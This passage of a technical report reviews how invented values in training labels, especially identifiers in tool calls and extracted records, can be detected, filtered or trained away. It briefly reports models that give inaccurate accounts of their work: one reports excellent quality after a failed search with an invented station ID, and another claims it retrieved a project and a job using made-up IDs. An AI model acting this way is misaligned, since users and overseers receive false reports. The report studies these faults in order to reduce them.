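Merdjanovska and colleagues found that weighting the loss by error type works best when the weights match the labelling model's typical errors, so this method also needs a small set of clean labels.

Loss truncation is worth trying before cleaning when a dataset is large and has no checker, and its faults are scattered and hard to predict, such as emails matched to the wrong messages. It is a poor choice for a fault that most labels share. The method ignores a fixed share $c$ of the examples even when the dataset is clean, so setting $c$ requires checking a sample by hand.

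Control tags are better than deletion when the flagged pairs are too valuable to lose. Deleting every reply with a case number would halve the share of complaints in the company's training data, while tagging would keep them all. Rewriting the replies would also keep them, and unlike tagging, it would not teach the model to invent numbers under one of the tags. Tags therefore make most sense when rewriting is too expensive or unreliable.

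Masking is suited to labels where an unsupported word appears in a useful sentence and deleting the word would leave the sentence ungrammatical or incomplete. If the whole sentence can go, deleting it is safer, because the model then never reads the unsupported word during training. The case for soft labels as a substitute for cleaning is the weakest, but a company that already trains its model with a larger teacher can add them with little extra effort.

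None of these methods teaches the model to copy a case number from its input, so completing the training inputs is still the better fix if the company can supply the number in live use.

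## Invented identifiers in tool calls and extracted records

In tool calling, a language model operates other software. Its input describes the functions it can use, and it answers with a function's name and arguments, which are the values the function needs. A program then runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. In record extraction, the model instead uses a document to fill in the fields of a form or database entry, such as the supplier and total from an invoice.

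Suppose the kettle company gives its model a function for cancelling orders that requires an order number. The training labels might come from logs of human agents' actions. The agent had the order open on screen, so the log contains the number, but the customer wrote only "Please cancel my kettle". A model trained on such pairs learns to fill in an order number whether or not it has been given one.

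An invented order number in a tool call goes straight into the company's software, whereas a customer who receives an invented case number in a letter can at least question it. If the order number belongs to another customer, a cancellation request cancels the wrong order. If it belongs to nobody, a search returns no results, and the model may report that there is nothing to find.

### When a list of allowed values is enough

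*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes such an empty result in a simulated aircraft factory. A user asked about defects at the bonding station, and the model, Qwen3-32B, searched the database for "BOND-1". The station's real identifier was S4, so the search found nothing. The model then reported excellent quality, although the station had the highest defect rate on the line that week.

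Chethan then asked the model 72 everyday questions about five simulated factories and a warehouse. When the functions accepted any text as an identifier, the model invented 31 of the 72 identifiers (43%), and only 14 questions led to correct results. The causes of the other 27 failures are unclear because Chethan's results table lists 27 empty results as a separate group, but the text counts them among the consequences of the 31 inventions.

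When the function descriptions listed the allowed identifiers, all 72 results were correct. The list rules out nonexistent identifiers by design, so it is more informative that the model never chose a wrong identifier from the list. With only 72 questions, the true rate of wrong choices could still be as high as about 4%. The descriptions also contained background information on each station. Chethan did not test a list without this information, but expects that it would prevent most invented identifiers.

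Chethan used the model without fine-tuning it for these functions, so cleaning a dataset would not have helped. The likely cause is that a function requires a value the model does not have, as the required form fields did in Usman's experiment. A list of the identifiers is the right remedy when they are few and known in advance, such as the stations in a factory.

The kettle company has too many order numbers to list, but its software could list the open orders of the customer who is writing. It could also check each call before running it. Chethan's system does this, rejecting unknown identifiers and returning the valid ones. For orders, the software should also check that the number belongs to the customer.

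### Faulty arguments in training data

If the software can't supply a list, the model's behaviour depends more on its training. Public tool-calling datasets contain many faulty labels. In *Quality Matters*, Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets whose requests and calls came mainly from ChatGPT. ToolBench has 125,000 training examples for about 16,000 real functions. ToolAlpaca has 4,200 examples for 2,300 functions and is simpler, with one or two calls per request compared with up to five in ToolBench.

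In one faulty example, the user asks for the weather at "a specific location" without naming it, and the label calls a function with the address "San Francisco", which nothing in the request supports. Another example has an omission instead. The user wants a logo for a blog called "The Creative Mind", but the label leaves the name empty.

Iskander and colleagues had GPT-3.5 check all the examples against six criteria. Three concern the request, which should contain the necessary details, make sense as a whole and be possible to fulfil with the available functions. The other three concern the calls, which should have the right arguments, cover the whole request and include nothing superfluous. Arguments were missing or did not match the request in 47.9% of the ToolBench examples and 33.1% of the ToolAlpaca examples. At least one of the six criteria was not met in 84.0% of the ToolBench examples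 and 44.8% of the ToolAlpaca examples.

GPT-3.5 did poorly when the question was simply whether the arguments were correct, so the researchers divided the check into two steps:

1. The model reads the request and writes down the value it gives for each argument, or notes that it gives none.
2. The model compares these values with the arguments in the label. The label fails if the values differ, or if it has a value where the request gave none.

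On 50 ToolBench examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the two-step check found 92% of the faulty calls, compared with 71% for the direct question. Its precision was slightly lower, 63% against 69%, so more than a third of its flags were wrong. That is acceptable for filtering a very large dataset, where losing some sound examples matters little, but it would be a nuisance for a company that wants to repair each flagged call by hand.

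The two overall shares are also rough estimates. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that the human annotators found faulty arguments in about half of the 50 examples from each dataset. Faulty arguments may therefore be no less common in ToolAlpaca than in ToolBench, although samples of 50 have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024, *xLAM*) found the same fault when they combined public datasets to train tool-calling models at Salesforce. Calls frequently contained values that appeared neither in the user's request nor in earlier steps. The researchers did not publish a rate, but attributed the fault to the language models that had written much of the data. Some calls also used functions or argument names that did not exist, which a program can detect by checking them against the function descriptions. Others had the right value in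 the wrong format, such as a list stored as text, and a program could convert most of these.

### Values the model may infer

Zhang and colleagues could not find invented values with a simple text search, because a correct argument often differs from the wording of the request. If a customer asks for delivery "tomorrow", the correct argument is a date that the message doesn't contain. So they used language models to judge each step of a conversation.

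*Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o as a judge and gives it a rule for telling these cases apart. Specific values that only the user can supply, such as a user ID, product ID or flight number, must appear in the conversation, while other values, such as search keywords, only have to follow from it. A single invented value makes the whole call faulty. People checked 50 cases that GPT-4o had classified as invented values and agreed with 45.

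The rule also shows which arguments need a judge at all. For the kettle company, a practical version could be:

| Argument in the label | Permitted source | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Order number, customer ID | The customer's message or the result of an earlier call | Search for the exact string |
| Delivery date, product category | A sound inference from the message | Judge model |
| Language, number of results per page | The function's description or a house rule | List of default values |

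The check has to count the results of earlier calls as a source, as Zhang and colleagues do, because a model often looks up an identifier before using it. The check should ignore any text that comes after the call in the log. Otherwise, an order number would pass because it appears in the cancellation confirmation.

### What filtering improves

To find out whether clean examples produce better models, Iskander and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a model from 2023, on different parts of ToolBench. They tested it on 420 requests that they had checked or corrected by hand. The pass rate is the share of requests that the model handled adequately, as judged by ChatGPT:

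| Training data | Examples | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 10,000 | 35% | 31–39% |
| Sound requests | 10,000 | 49% | 44–53% |
| Sound requests and calls | 10,000 | 52% | 47–56% |
| Sound requests and calls, high usefulness score | 10,000 | 54% | 49–58% |
| Unfiltered | 73,000 | 45% | 40–49% |

The usefulness score measures how well the model solves seven test tasks after reading the example in its prompt, before any fine-tuning. The best filtered set led to a higher pass rate than an unfiltered one seven times its size.

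Most of the improvement over the random sample came from removing faulty requests. Removing faulty calls as well, including those with wrong arguments, added only three points, which could be chance. But the two filters overlap, because arguments were more often wrong when the request lacked details. If a request doesn't name a location, whoever writes the call has to invent one or leave it out.

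Filtering brought no clear gain on ToolAlpaca. A model trained on 2,000 filtered examples passed 55% of the tests, compared with 56% for all 4,200 examples and 48% for a random 2,000. With only 100 test requests, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points.

A model can pass a task with an invented argument, so a higher pass rate does not mean that it invents fewer of them. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on 5,000 ToolBench examples passed 82.6% of tasks, but only 65.3% when they excluded passes that depended on a hallucinated call. About a fifth of the apparent successes were therefore unreliable. Their count of hallucinated calls includes unsuitable functions, pointless repetitions and wrong formats as well as invented values.

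In one of these tasks, a user wanted to download a translated document "for the job in the project" but didn't identify either. The model called one function with the project ID "project123" and then another with the job ID "job123". The test environment returned success messages for both calls, and the model told the user that it had retrieved the project and the job.

When Xu and colleagues increased the number of ToolBench training examples from 1,000 to 5,000, the model completed more tasks reliably, but its hallucination rate stayed level or rose slightly. This agrees with the loss formula, in which more data does not reduce the loss from missing information. Xu and colleagues suspect that ToolBench contains too few examples where the right response is not to make the call.

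### Training the model to ask for missing values

Developers can add such cases by removing a required value from a request and changing the label from a tool call to a question for the user, which is the tool-calling version of an abstention label.

Xu and colleagues started with 10,000 ToolBench tasks. They left 4,000 unchanged, removed values from 3,000 and replaced the functions in the other 3,000 with unsuitable ones. They relabelled the altered tasks so that the correct response was to ask the user or look for other functions. After fine-tuning, they added preference training, which favoured a correct call over a question and a question over a hallucinated call.

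The table gives the average share of hallucinated calls per task. Of the 958 test tasks, 262 lacked a value and 348 lacked a suitable function, so 64% could not be solved as given:

| Model | Ordinary ToolBench data | Fine-tuned on the changed tasks | With preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 23.4% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.2% | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| ToolLLaMA 7B | 56.5% | 29.0% | 18.3% |

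Changing the labels roughly halved the rate for all three models. In the translation task, the fully trained Llama model tried to list the user's projects instead of inventing an ID. When that failed because it had no access token, it asked the user for help.

Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, measured the drawbacks of this kind of training. To create an example with missing information, a program picks one required argument, and a language model rewrites the request to omit that argument's value and writes a question asking for it. The instructions forbid phrases such as "a specific location", which would reveal that something is missing. The examples use only functions with at least two required arguments, so that some content remains in the request.

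Their test offers four prepared responses: a direct answer, a call, a question to the user and a statement that the model cannot help. The model's choice is the response to which it gives the highest probability. The table compares three versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,062 requests with a missing value and 1,295 complete ones:

| Choice | Ordinary tool-calling data | With When2Call examples | With preference training |
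|---|---|---|---|
| Value missing, model makes the call | 69% | 27% | 24% |
| Value missing, model asks for it | 27% | 71% | 64% |
| Request complete, model makes the call | 97% | 88% | 77% |

Both kinds of training greatly reduced calls with a missing value, but they also made the model more likely to ask for information when it already had everything it needed. Preference training looked better on a separate benchmark in which the model writes the calls itself. Accuracy there was 62.2% with ordinary data, 57.5% with the added examples and 62.5% with preference training. Ross and colleagues also found that multiple choice can underestimate models trained on their examples, because these models adapt to particular wordings. A company should therefore count needless questions in replies that its own model writes.

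With ordinary fine-tuning, Ross and colleagues got the best overall results when the training data had two examples of tool calls for every example in which the model asks a question or refuses.

If one tool call in a longer conversation contains an invented argument, the rest of the conversation can still be useful for training. In *ToolMind Technical Report*, Yang, Le and colleagues (2025) had language models play the user, the assistant and the software. The user held back some details so that the assistant had to ask for them. A judge model then checked every turn and masked the faulty ones so that training did not reward them. Each sound turn became a separate example that included the full conversation up to that point.

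The faulty turns therefore stay in the input of later examples. This can teach a model to recover from a mistake, but it can also mislead an audit. If the assistant invents an order number in its third turn and uses it again in its fifth, a text search finds the number in the input and passes the later call. The search should accept identifiers only from the user or from the software's results.

Training Qwen3-14B on the whole ToolMind dataset raised its average score on τ-bench, a test with retail and airline customers, from 38.8% to 53.0%. That gain reflects all the new data, so it does not show how much the masking contributed.

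### Empty fields in extracted records

A model extracting records usually can't ask anyone for a missing value, but it can leave the field empty instead. In the court rulings that Vargas and colleagues used, some labels contained values that weren't in the passages given to the model, because people had corrected the labels against the full rulings.

The researchers recognised that these examples should have had empty labels, but they discarded the examples instead, reducing the dataset from 1,120 to 861. The model trained on the smaller set was 9.4 percentage points more accurate, so removing unsupported labels helped even though it meant losing almost a quarter of the data.

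Discarding gives the model less practice with inputs that lack the value, which it will meet often. In a test on 30 rulings, the search programs found the right passages only 81% to 83% of the time. Fine-tuning did reduce invented values on passages without an answer, by 8 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and by much more for the weaker 7-billion-parameter version. But Vargas and colleagues did not train a model with empty labels, so their study doesn't show which choice is better.

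The tool-calling results support keeping examples whose input lacks the value, with empty labels, in about the proportion expected in live use. Discarding them makes more sense if the software can ensure that every input contains the value. A confidence threshold is not a good substitute for either approach. Vargas and colleagues found no cut-off for the probability of an answer's least likely token that separated correct values from wrong ones.

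### Having AI models repair the data

Newer models can do much of this cleaning themselves. In *AutoDataBench*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) planted seven kinds of fault, including wrong arguments, wrong functions and calls that did not fit the request, in a pool of about 40,000 tool-calling examples. They asked seven leading language models to build a training set of up to 16,000 examples from this pool, without telling them what was wrong.

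The models could not go through the examples one by one. They had to write programs and use a smaller language model for the bulk of the work. After each attempt, a fixed procedure trained Qwen2-1.5B on the new dataset and returned its score, and the models could try up to 20 times within 24 hours. The scores give the accuracy of the trained model's calls:

| Training data | Test examples like the training data | Separate benchmark |
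|---|---|---|
| Random sample with faults | 70.5% | 55.2% |
| Repaired by AI models (range of averages) | 80.8–82.0% | 57.3–59.4% |
| Same source without planted faults | 81.7% | 60.2% |

The repaired datasets were about as good as the clean one on examples like the training data, but they recovered 41% to 84% of the difference on the separate benchmark. The first result probably overstates how well the repairs worked, because the models used that score as feedback and Yuan and colleagues counted the best attempt in each run.

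In one of the more successful repairs, GLM-5.2 found that wrong arguments were lowering the score and focused its checks on them. It converted numbers stored as text into numeric values but left identifiers containing letters unchanged, even where the function's description gave the wrong type.

The test covers requests that need one or more calls and requests that none of the functions can fulfil, but it has no category for requests with a missing value. A high score therefore doesn't show that the trained model would ask for an order number instead of inventing one. The models also had 2,000 clean test examples to guide them. A company with a faulty archive would first have to build such a set by hand.
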